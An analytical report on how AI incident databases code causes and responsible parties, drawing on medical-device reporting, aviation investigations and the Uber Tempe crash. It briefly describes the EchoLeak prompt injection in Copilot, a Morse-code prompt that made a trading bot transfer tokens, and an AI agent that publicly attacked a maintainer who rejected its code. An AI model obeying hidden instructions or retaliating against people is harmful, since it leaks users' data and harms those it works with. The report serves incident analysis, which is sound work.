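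A MAUDE report doesn't establish that the device caused the event. Manufacturers must report when a device *may* have contributed, and the FDA tells users of its data service to assume all results are unvalidated. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment for high blood pressure, notes that a reported event may reflect the patient's condition, a difficult procedure or an incomplete account. MAUDE also doesn't record how often doctors used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about one hospital monitoring platform, but in both the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

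Some AI failures never become reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single result is clearly wrong, since one in five people with that score should be healthy. The fault is visible only across the whole group, so a system built on individual events can't capture it. Such a system also misses the gradual decline of a device whose patients have changed. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. These would help with causes that incident reports can't reveal, though a manufacturer can't report a change it hasn't noticed.

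Manufacturers also don't report everything they should, despite their legal duty. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of device reporting in general, which found that the FDA had allowed some companies to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. As a result, at least 12,000 adverse events were missing from the count.

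### What AI incident records could borrow

Editors of AI incidents could adopt much of this coding without any legal powers. The easiest part to copy is recording the observed problem separately from its cause. In the Australian Deloitte case, the observed problem was false references, which were clear in August 2025. An editor could have recorded the conclusion as "not yet available" until finding Deloitte's letter. The closest code would then be D1501, because Deloitte blamed its AI tools but nobody has established which model produced which false reference. IMDRF allows several conclusions in one report, so the editor could add a second for the failure to check the references.

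A field for the type of investigation would be even more useful. An editor could enter "press reports only", "company statement", "court finding" or "test of the system". A reader who saw "press reports only" beside a root cause stated with confidence would know to treat that cause with caution. The OECD's summary of the Deloitte affair, which named GPT-4o as the cause, would have carried that label.

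The code for having no suitable term would help in AI incident records because AI systems keep failing in new ways. IMDRF tells coders who regularly need this code to request a new term. It revises the terminology every year. Boldrick and Pugh (2025), in *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting*, counted 36 new terms, 56 changed ones and eight retired ones in one update. Coders can still look up retired codes but can't select them for new reports. If the AI Incident Database had retired its "unknown" tags in this way instead of merging them, researchers could still interpret older copies of the data.

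The ban on "pending" codes in final reports is harder to apply to AI incident records. A manufacturer has to finish its investigation because a regulator is waiting for the result. Many AI incidents will never be investigated this way, so volunteer editors may have no result to wait for. They could set a date to recheck an entry and, if they find nothing new, replace "pending" with "no further information found".

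Other parts of the scheme assume that the device can be identified. A manufacturer's report begins with the name of a device even when the manufacturer knows nothing about the event, and none of the seven lists has a code for an unidentified device or an unknown maker. IMDRF (2020) notes that effective monitoring also requires a way to identify devices and their categories. The code "Device Not Returned" makes sense for a hip implant because the manufacturer knows which device it is waiting for, but nobody knows which company's image generator was used in the Manila fire hoax.

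The codes for misuse also depend on a device having a stated purpose and instructions. A chatbot will attempt almost any task, so it is much harder to decide whether a consultant who used one to complete a list of sources was misusing it. In the X-ray case, the only component listed is "Computer Software", which would be little help if the software ran on another company's language model.

An AI version of the scheme would therefore need an eighth list, for the identity of the system. The list could have separate codes for a known product with an unknown model, a known model with an unknown version, and a system that nobody has identified. It would also need to allow separate entries for the product and the model inside it, because different companies may have built them.

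## The view that an independent investigator should determine the cause

When an airliner crashes, a public body determines the cause, rather than the airline or the manufacturer. It takes charge of the wreckage, reads the flight recorders, interviews witnesses and publishes its conclusions. The cause goes into the accident database only after that. Supporters of the fourth view want something similar for serious AI incidents. In the medical-device system, the maker of a heart monitor that displayed a normal rhythm during heart attacks could report the failure as its users' mistake, whereas an outside investigator would have had no interest in protecting the product.

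### Annex 13

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains them. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the central rule that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts can still decide who must pay, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

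The airlines' trade association summarises the procedure in IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The country where the accident happened normally investigates, through an authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. It must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the inquiry needs it. The countries responsible for the aircraft's registration, operator, design and manufacture must supply relevant information, and each may send a representative. The investigation then produces a series of documents:

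1. After an accident that attracts heightened public attention, the authority publishes a preliminary report within 30 days, containing established facts.
2. It sends a draft of the final report to the other countries, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. If it rejects a comment, it attaches the comment to the report.
3. It publishes the final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise it issues a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.
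4. It sends ICAO a short coded record of the event.

An AI incident record usually begins with the fourth step. An editor fills in the coded fields within days or weeks of the first news story, and in most cases nobody carries out the other three steps.

### Coding an event that nobody can explain

ICAO keeps separate code lists for events, for the factors that explain them, and for the people and organisations involved. A simpler set of broad categories, such as "Bird" and "Runway Excursion", accompanies the events list. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013) lets a coder give one event several categories. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, the coder enters both without having to decide which mattered more.

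According to ICAO (2017), the aviation category "Unknown or Undetermined" covers missing aircraft and any event with too little information to classify, even if more is expected. "Other" is for events that the coder understands but that fit no category. The medical-device codes make the same distinction, but unlike the aviation category, they also separate cases where the answer is pending from those where it will never be known.

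These categories describe what happened, so an event can have a clear category and an unknown cause. In August 2023 a Beech C-99 crashed near Litchfield, Maine, killing an instructor and the pilot he was training. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) gave the probable cause as a fault in the pitch trim of the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, "that was not identified in the available evidence". The NTSB coded the defining event as a system failure outside the engines and the finding as "Stabilizer control system - Unknown/Not determined". An editor could similarly record an AI incident by naming the product and marking the fault inside it as undetermined.

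Aviation databases have had some of the same problems as AI databases. Bird strikes went under "Other" until the taxonomy team gave them a category in 2008, and the team suggested that users recode their old data. Majumdar (2021), in *Analysis of General Aviation fixed-wing aircraft accidents involving inflight loss of control*, notes that the NTSB has had one code for "Altitude" and another for "Proper altitude", both for pilots who failed to keep the correct height. Counting only one code misses some of these cases, as with the variant tags for deepfake developers in the AI Incident Database. But aviation has a check that the AI databases lack. According to ICAO, an international group that includes regulators and manufacturers reviews how countries have classified accidents to larger aeroplanes.

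### Findings, probable cause and contributing factors

In the NTSB's conclusions, a finding is anything the investigation established, including which possibilities it ruled out. The probable cause is the Board's explanation of the accident and can have more than one element. Contributing factors are conditions that helped bring about the accident but that the Board does not include in the probable cause.

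A minor collision shows how NTSB separates the probable cause from a contributing factor. A tug driver pushing a regional jet backwards didn't stop when a colleague signalled, and the jet's tail struck another jet. NTSB gave the probable cause as the lack of communication between the two workers and the driver's failure to watch the colleague. The contributing factor was lightning near the airport, which was why the ground crew weren't wearing headsets. With headsets, the driver might have heard a warning.

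NTSB staff also code each finding. For a 2023 helicopter crash in Texas, the codes in NTSB (2025) include "Main rotor control - Not used/operated" and "Use of medication/drugs - Pilot". The FAA's *Data Dictionary* for the database lists a separate field for whether a finding was a cause or a factor. A researcher can therefore find every crash coded for medication, whether the Board considered it a cause or a factor. GMF, the scheme for inferring technical failures, has labels for how sure the coder is but none for how much a failure mattered. The FAA notes that preliminary reports contain no causes.

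The companies involved take part in the investigation as "parties". They supply experts and help to gather facts, but the NTSB reserves the analysis for its own staff, and its five board members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). This is a compromise, because the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. The same would be true of a new AI model.

Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. A company can therefore explain a design decision to investigators without worrying that a jury will read the Board's opinion of it. The European Commission's form for AI incidents offers less protection, since it states only that a report is not an admission. But the American rule doesn't cover criminal trials, and it doesn't stop claimants from hiring their own experts,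 who can reach the same conclusion, or newspapers from quoting the report.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Press accounts of the cause changed several times. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported the next day that Tempe's police chief thought the video might shift the blame to Herzberg. The San Francisco Chronicle put the chief's view in a headline, although the police investigation had only just begun, as Voice Media Group later pointed out. AZ Bike Law, a blog, quotes the chief as also saying that her department doesn't determine fault in collisions.

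After the NTSB published a preliminary report in May, attention moved to the car. KQED reported that the car hadn't slowed down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. In November 2019 the NTSB released more documents, and KPBS (2019) emphasised that the software had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. An editor who relied on the news would have recorded the cause first as the victim, then as the brakes, and then as the software.

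The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), drew on data that Uber supplied from the car. These are the main events before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object |
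| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It changes back to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

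Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg was standing still or moving along the next lane, even though she was steadily crossing the road. The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it used the delay to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to react. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, the system would not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

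With data this detailed, anyone can attempt a rough but-for test. The car was doing 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to act, so the margin is too small to show that immediate full braking would have avoided the collision. But it would probably have slowed the car to well below 39 mph by the time it reached her.

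The Board nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

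The Board listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one and rarely checked its recordings of operators. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, partly out of concern about radar interference, according to the Board's vice chairman.

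Two further contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. The Board also criticised the federal road-safety regulator for leaving safety assessments voluntary, but did not list it as a contributing factor. Uber and Arizona's transport department were both parties to the investigation and helped establish the facts, but the Board still faulted both in its conclusions.

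### Looking above the operator

Investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to organise findings like these. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published it in 2000, and NASA has its own version. It has four levels. The coder starts with the act closest to the accident and works upwards, asking at each level what made the failure below it more likely. The Tempe findings fit roughly as follows:

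| Level | What it covers | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, judgement or perception, and breaches of rules | The operator watched her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The person's mental and physical state, teamwork, and working environment | Automation complacency, and a driving system that needed constant watching |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, badly planned work, known problems left uncorrected, and supervisors' own breaches | Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators |
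| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | Uber's weak safety culture and risk assessment |

The scheme stops coders from settling for "human error" when a company made the error likely. But two coders could reasonably put the same decision in different categories. For example, Uber's decision to remove the second operator could count as badly planned work or as a decision about resources.

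HFACS also fits AI incidents imperfectly. Its lowest level covers unsafe acts by people, so a coder has to treat the software's misclassification of Herzberg as part of the operator's working environment. The highest of its four levels is the organisation, which leaves no place for Arizona's lack of oversight or for a member of the public outside the company's chain of command, such as Herzberg.

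### The objection to a probable cause

Some safety researchers, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, think investigators shouldn't name a probable cause. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that every event in a chain has earlier causes, so an investigator's choice of where to stop is partly arbitrary. Investigators often stop at the operator, whose mistake came last and is easy to understand. The organisation can then discipline or retrain that person without changing anything else.

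Leveson also objects to treating an accident as a chain of failures, because accidents can happen when every component works as designed. The one-second delay at Tempe worked as designed, and it was a reasonable precaution against false alarms if an alert human was ready to brake. The human had completed the same route 73 times and so had good reason to think the car could handle it. Leveson would therefore ask why the controls at each level, from the operator up to the regulator, failed to limit the risk. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, goes further and argues that investigators construct causes more than they find them.

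Investigators have a good answer to part of this. The NTSB describes safety recommendations as the most important product of its work, and it addressed the six in its Tempe report to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials, and Uber. None went to the operator, and several asked for safeguards against inattentive operators, so naming the operator clearly didn't end the inquiry. Annex 13 also lets a final report list causes, contributing factors or both, and asks for the "deeper systemic" ones as well as the immediate ones.

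The NTSB can also name an organisation's failings as the probable cause. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The Air Current reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and ineffective enforcement and audits by the Federal Aviation Administration.

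However, this example also supports Leveson. If the Board had treated Tempe in the same way, Uber's safety culture would have been the probable cause, and the operator's phone would have had the same role as the missing bolts. The evidence allowed either choice. The line between a cause and a contributing factor depends partly on what the Board wants to emphasise, and a database that copies only the probable cause will present that emphasis as a fact about the crash.

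Readers don't always notice the distinction between a probable cause and a contributing factor. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reported that the NTSB had listed the pedestrian, the owner, the operator and the regulators as probable causes, but the NTSB listed only the operator that way. An editor of AI incidents would do best to copy the contributing factors along with the probable cause and to state that the NTSB made the distinction.

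### A framework for AI agents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the Tempe crash as its example of an AI incident that outsiders could study in depth, because official investigators had published the details. One researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the reports. Richards and colleagues found that most entries in the AI Incident Database have no such reports. Only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response from a developer or deployer since the database's editors began collecting these responses in 2023.

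Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted the human-factors approach for investigators of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and email. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
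- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in the agent's handling of the task. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and the other two groups help explain them. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe an agent's observable behaviour, and don't assume that it thinks as a person does.

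They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal the user's confidential data. The hidden instructions were a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to block them or the leak was a system factor. But the public information doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first error would call for separating emails from commands more clearly, and the second for training the model to refuse.

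An investigator would need Copilot's logs to decide between them. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the causes it can reveal, and these are the most important:

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding logs and records of updates | Yes | No | No |
| User's request and outside content, such as emails | No | Yes | No |
| Tool versions and error messages | No | Yes | No |
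| The model's reasoning trace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the same version, to rerun the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Investigators could look for the cause of EchoLeak in the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working through a task, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output. Rerunning the event with one element changed would be a useful check. If Copilot still leaked the data after investigators marked the email as untrusted, confusion about the email's source would be a less likely explanation.

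The framework covers the agent's design, surroundings and behaviour but, unlike HFACS, has no category for the people who supervise the agent. In the Australian Deloitte case, a coder could list the chatbot's invention of sources as a cognitive error but would have no obvious category for the staff's failure to check them. In the Tempe case, Uber's failure to watch its recordings would be just as hard to classify. Ezell and colleagues say their list isn't complete, and an investigator could fill this gap by using HFACS's upper two levels alongside it.

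### What an AI investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues want governments to build the technical capacity to investigate causes, as they have in aviation and finance, and to require companies to keep and share the necessary data. For severe incidents, investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. The proposal focuses more on these requirements than on the design of an agency.

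The European AI Office already has some of the necessary powers, but it also enforces the AI Act. Annex 13 requires an investigator to be independent of the regulator, and both American cases show why. The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight after the Tempe crash and the aviation regulator's audits after the door-plug accident. An office that investigated incidents involving systems it supervised would have to publish similar criticism of itself.

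Investigators would also need help from abroad. If an Australian agency had looked into the Deloitte report, American companies would have held much of the evidence about the models. Annex 13 obliges the country that designed an aircraft to supply information about it, but no equivalent treaty covers AI.

Publication would matter most to the editors of public databases. Ezell and colleagues expect that only regulators and a few others will see confidential evidence, and they suggest releasing part of the data or regular summaries of trends. A statement of the cause and a general description of the evidence for it would be enough for an incident record.

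### Cost, volume and lost evidence

Full investigations are expensive and slow. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for completing an investigation, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times.

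Whether there are too many AI incidents to investigate depends on which count is used. The OECD's monitor processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day, which no agency could examine individually. But Richards and colleagues counted only 962 incidents in the whole AI Incident Database in March 2025, and the NTSB handles about 1,200 aviation cases a year and 60 in other kinds of transport. An agency the size of the NTSB could perhaps look at every incident now added to the database, though not in depth.

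The NTSB doesn't investigate every accident in depth either. NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains that the agency assigns each case to a class that determines how thoroughly it is investigated. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that NTSB staff travel to a small fraction of accidents, and that in recent years they have left the on-scene work to others in roughly one in five fatal crashes. The factors in deciding whether to travel include likely media coverage and whether a celebrity was on board. If an AI agency chose its cases this way, the incidents with well-established causes would be the famous ones, and coders who used them as precedents would get a distorted idea of why ordinary systems fail. Choosing some cases at random would reduce this distortion.

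The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence may be gone before an investigator can examine it. Companies delete logs on a schedule, whereas the wreckage of a crash stays in place until someone moves it. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The first press enquiry about Deloitte's Australian report came 49 days after the firm delivered it. Under a 30-day rule, the exchanges that produced the false citations would already have been deleted.

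Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary or if harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent handles someone's money. Longer storage reduces privacy, because the logs contain everything users typed. The longer storage for high-risk tasks also wouldn't have covered the Deloitte case unless someone had classified formatting footnotes as high-risk.

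An order to preserve logs must also be addressed to a specific party. To identify that party in the Manila fire hoax, an investigator would have to trace the sender, then the app, then the model behind it, and few governments would pay for that after a false alarm.

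## Whether developer and deployer are enough

Most incident records have only two fields for the parties that acted, developer and deployer, so even an investigator who traced every party would have to fit them into those two. In the earlier hiring example, the software that rejected older applicants could easily involve seven parties. One company makes the base model, and another fine-tunes it on past job applications. The supplier builds the screening software, a cloud company runs it, and a job site passes on the applications. The supermarket is the employer, and one of its managers uses the software.

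The AI Incident Database can record all of them. Atherton and McGregor count anyone who "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology as a developer, so the first three companies go in the developer field. The supermarket and its manager are both deployers, since the supermarket chose the software and the manager used it. The cloud service and the job site go under implicated systems.

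AIAAIC would sort the same parties differently. It once had a single field for operators but now has separate fields for developers and deployers. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of AIAAIC's entries, reproduces its definitions, under which a deployer can be whoever manages the system from day to day or the platform that hosts or carries it. Both the supermarket and the cloud company would therefore be listed as deployers, although the cloud company had no say in who got a job.

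A reader of either database couldn't tell what each company did. Suppose the past job applications came from a chain that rarely hired anyone over 50. The record would list three developers but wouldn't show that the fine-tuner introduced the bias. A researcher who counted incidents by developer would count this one against the maker of the base model too, and a regulator wouldn't know whose data to examine.

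The roles of developer and deployer fit even less well when the failure lies between systems. For example, one program may pass AI output to another that assumes the same input always gives the same result, and each may work as its maker intended. According to *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), existing incident taxonomies deal with single systems and cover these boundary failures least.

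Still, there are good reasons to keep the roles few and broad. Almost half of reported incidents have no known developer, so a record with seven role fields would be mostly blank. Editors also rarely learn from a news story whether a start-up trained its own model, adapted someone else's or just rebranded it.

### What the main schemes can record

Some schemes divide up incidents in ways that don't match developer and deployer at all. The newest is the Agent Incident Registry, which covers AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe its 487 records of failures, attacks and security demonstrations that became public between 2022 and September 2026. These are the main entries about parties and causes in six schemes:

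| Scheme | Who or what took part | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Developer, deployer, harmed party, implicated system | Only through optional schemes such as GMF |
| AIAAIC | Developer, deployer (including hosts and platforms), system | Issues with the system, its governance or third parties |
| CSET | AI system, harmed entity | Yes, no or maybe for a clear link between the system and the harm |
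| MIT causal taxonomy | The AI Incident Database's own entries | AI, human or other as the main cause |
| OECD framework | AI system, any other AI systems involved | Direct cause or contributing factor, such as misuse or human error |
| Agent Incident Registry | Vendor, target | Agent acted, AI was the target, human acted on the output, or a researcher only drew out a response |

Unlike the developer and deployer fields, MIT's three-category field records the kind of thing that a source presents as the main cause. The developer field names whoever built the system, whatever part the system played in the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the right label is "AI" if the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, and "Human" if it arises from something a person did, such as choosing poor training data or misusing the system.

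A developer who chose bad data and a scammer who cloned a voice would both be labelled "Human". A chatbot that invents a source is labelled "AI", although it also has a developer and a deployer, so no rule can convert "Human" and "AI" into "developer" and "deployer", or the reverse.

The totals are easy to misread for the same reason. Of 988 classified incidents, 699 (71%) have AI as the main cause, 281 have a human and eight have "Other", but people may also be to blame for incidents attributed mainly to AI. The same page lists 416 incidents as intentional, so at least 135 of these must have a main cause other than a human. In many of them, presumably, somebody used AI to do harm on purpose and the automatic classifier recorded AI as the main cause.

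The Agent Incident Registry is better at separating what the software did from what a person did with it. The agent acted in 380 records, was the target in 69, and produced output that a person acted on in 36. The other two records only show a model's response to a prompt. Kumar and colleagues count a request as the agent's own action if no human choice came between the trigger and the request. By this rule, Microsoft's Copilot acted in the EchoLeak case, even though an outsider had written the hidden instructions.

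Curators can also mark a causal role as debatable, and they did so in 113 records. Judging by the published totals, these include 65 of the 380 records in which the agent acted (17%) and 48 of the other 107 (45%). Curators evidently find it hard to distinguish an agent's act from a human's. The registry excludes deepfakes, so it does not cover the Manila fire hoax or most voice-cloning frauds.

### Who was responsible in 202 incidents

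For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, two researchers read 202 AIAAIC entries about privacy and ethics from 2023 and 2024 and recorded who was responsible. An incident could have more than one responsible entity.

| Responsible entity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| AI developer and affiliated partners | 67 |
| Malicious person | 51 |
| Organisation that adopted AI | 38 |
| Government authority that adopted AI | 20 |
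| AI algorithm | 14 |
| Organisation with a large dataset | 9 |
| User who misinterpreted the output | 1 |
| No information | 18 |

Unlike the AI Incident Database, these categories separate people who use AI to do harm from organisations that use it in ordinary work. For example, the database's *AI agent system developers* page includes the case of an X user who reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. The database lists both the user and Bankr, the company behind the bot, as deployers, so a researcher who counted deployers would treat the two alike.

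But the study uses "responsible" for both malicious people, who are at fault by definition, and algorithms, which can only be causes. Its example of a responsible algorithm is a chatbot that falsely accused a German journalist of serious crimes. The company that released the chatbot also passes the but-for test, whether or not it was at fault.

The figure of 67 for developers needs care too, because the category includes companies that deploy or maintain a system and is therefore wider than the developer field in a database. The figure also depends on which incidents were sampled. In 28 of them, organisations had reused people's data to train AI, and in 32 they had reused it to run AI features. A sample of car crashes or frauds would probably have given developers a smaller share.

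The researchers seldom named more than one responsible entity per incident. They assigned 200 labels to the 184 incidents for which they had information, so at most 16 incidents can have had more than one. Either most of these incidents had a single responsible party, or AIAAIC's short entries mentioned only one. The second explanation seems more likely, since developers had disclosed only six of the 202 incidents and organisations that adopted AI only four.

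Platforms fit awkwardly into the categories of developer and deployer. The study lists media platforms' lack of an AI policy as a cause of 12 incidents, but it has no category specifically for a platform that carried harmful material. It mentions social media companies mainly as owners of large datasets.

### Platforms and cloud hosts

Atherton and McGregor classify a social platform as an implicated system if it carried the material, and as a deployer only if it operated the AI. X is therefore an implicated system in the Morse code case.

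The rule is harder to apply when a platform uses its own AI to choose who sees the material. TikTok carried the AI-generated neo-Nazi propaganda in Incident 810, which makes it an implicated system. If a source showed that TikTok's recommendation algorithm had promoted the videos, TikTok would also be the deployer of a second AI system. Under AIAAIC's definition, TikTok is arguably a deployer whether or not its algorithm promoted the videos, so deployer totals from the two databases cannot be reliably compared.

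Incident records also tend to list cloud services as implicated systems, but they do the same with almost anything else that played a technical part in the event. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon Web Services (AWS) as an implicated system in a case where an attacker reportedly used AI to break into an AWS environment for extortion. AWS hosted the target, but the tag doesn't show whether it also ran the attacker's AI. A separate field for infrastructure providers could make this clear.

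The best evidence for such a field comes from inside Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 serious incidents on a cloud platform that runs AI models, including Llama models from Meta. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and the inference engine is the software that does it. The incidents took place between April and June 2025, and engineers assigned each to one of four categories, with close agreement when they checked a sample:

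| Cause | Examples | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine failure | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes | 94 |
| Infrastructure failure | Faulty machines, badly configured deployments | 31 |
| Model configuration failure | Wrong or missing request headers, invalid output | 25 |
| Operational failure | Late detection, uneven routing of traffic | 6 |

Most of these failures arose from the way Microsoft ran the models. Neither Meta nor a customer could have prevented a faulty machine in Microsoft's data centre. Some failures also affected the content of the answers. Ranganathan and colleagues report that speech output was occasionally malformed under heavy load. If this garbled a hospital's notes, an editor who could assign only the roles of developer and deployer would name the model's developer and the hospital. The company that ran the overloaded servers would be listed at most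 as a system.

However, public records would seldom need the new role for incidents like these. About 74% of the 156 incidents produced a general server error, so the user probably got no answer. Atherton and McGregor exclude outages unless they lead to something more serious, such as an interruption to emergency care. Only about five of the incidents involved invalid output from a badly configured model. Microsoft also kept the raw data confidential, so an outside editor could not have found the cause of a particular failure.

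The four categories also hide some of the complexity. When an incident had several contributing factors, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in the written summary. A summary with its sentences in a different order might have put the same incident in a different category.

A 2025 data leak shows that infrastructure can cause harm without a separate provider being to blame. According to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, a platform run by the software company Serviceaide exposed the health data of 483,000 Catholic Health patients because of a misconfigured database. If Serviceaide set up the database itself, a field for the technical cause would be more useful than one for another company. The leak may not belong in the collection, since Atherton and McGregor now exclude exposures caused by ordinary access-control failures without any contribution from AI.

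The main argument against adding an infrastructure role is that readers would assume any company listed was at fault. Suppose a cloud company hosts 30% of all AI products and its servers never fail. If editors always filled in the new field, the company would appear in about 30% of incidents, probably more than most developers. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count does not automatically indicate culpability, but people who copy the count may leave out the warning.

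Editors would also fill in the field unevenly, because reporters usually have no reason to mention who hosted a system. Some entries would be guesses, as the listing of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service probably was in the Newfoundland case.

A narrower role would meet most of these objections. Editors could use it only for providers whose acts or failures a source connects with the harm, and leave the rest under implicated systems. Microsoft would not qualify in the Australian Deloitte case, because nobody has suggested that a fault in Azure produced the false citations. Editors would also have to assign the role based on the company's part in the event, not its usual business. Hugging Face hosts AI models for other people, but it was a victim in July 2026, when OpenAI's models reportedly broke into its systems during a security test.

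### The Deloitte case under three schemes

An editor of the AI Incident Database could use Deloitte's letter to list OpenAI and Deloitte as developers, Deloitte as the deployer, and ChatGPT and MyAssist as the systems. Every name would be correct, but the fields are separate lists, so they would not show that Deloitte had built MyAssist on OpenAI's models and had no part in building ChatGPT. The deployer field also would not show that Deloitte's reviewers had missed some of the errors.

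MIT's classification lists "AI" as the main cause. This explains the invented sources well enough, but leaves out the failure of the human review that should have caught them. Deloitte admitted to both failures, and a single main cause can cover only one of them.

In the Agent Incident Registry, the closest role would be "human acted on output", since Deloitte's staff put the citations into the report. That role includes the human contribution but doesn't distinguish the employee who used the chatbot from the reviewer who trusted the result. The case might not qualify for the registry anyway, because Kumar and colleagues require a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or retrieval, and Deloitte's letter doesn't establish that the chatbots used tools or retrieval.

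An editor could avoid many of these losses by giving each AI system its own line, listing the company that built it, the underlying model, the host, and the person or organisation that used it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, expects something similar from organisations that use AI agents. According to Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, they must identify the third parties involved in each system and each party's role under data protection law. Separate lines would mean extra work for the editor, who for most incidents would know too little to complete them. But a partly blank line would still show which details were missing.

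### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. By Shambaugh's account, the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* states that nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model.

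The editors listed two deployers, "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun, the agent itself, which they also listed as an implicated system. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as a person or organisation, so the agent belongs only under systems. Listing it as a deployer implies that the software put itself into use, and a count of deployers would then include programs alongside the people who run them. For the unidentified operator, the editors could use "AI agent system deployers", a class that already appears in other entries.

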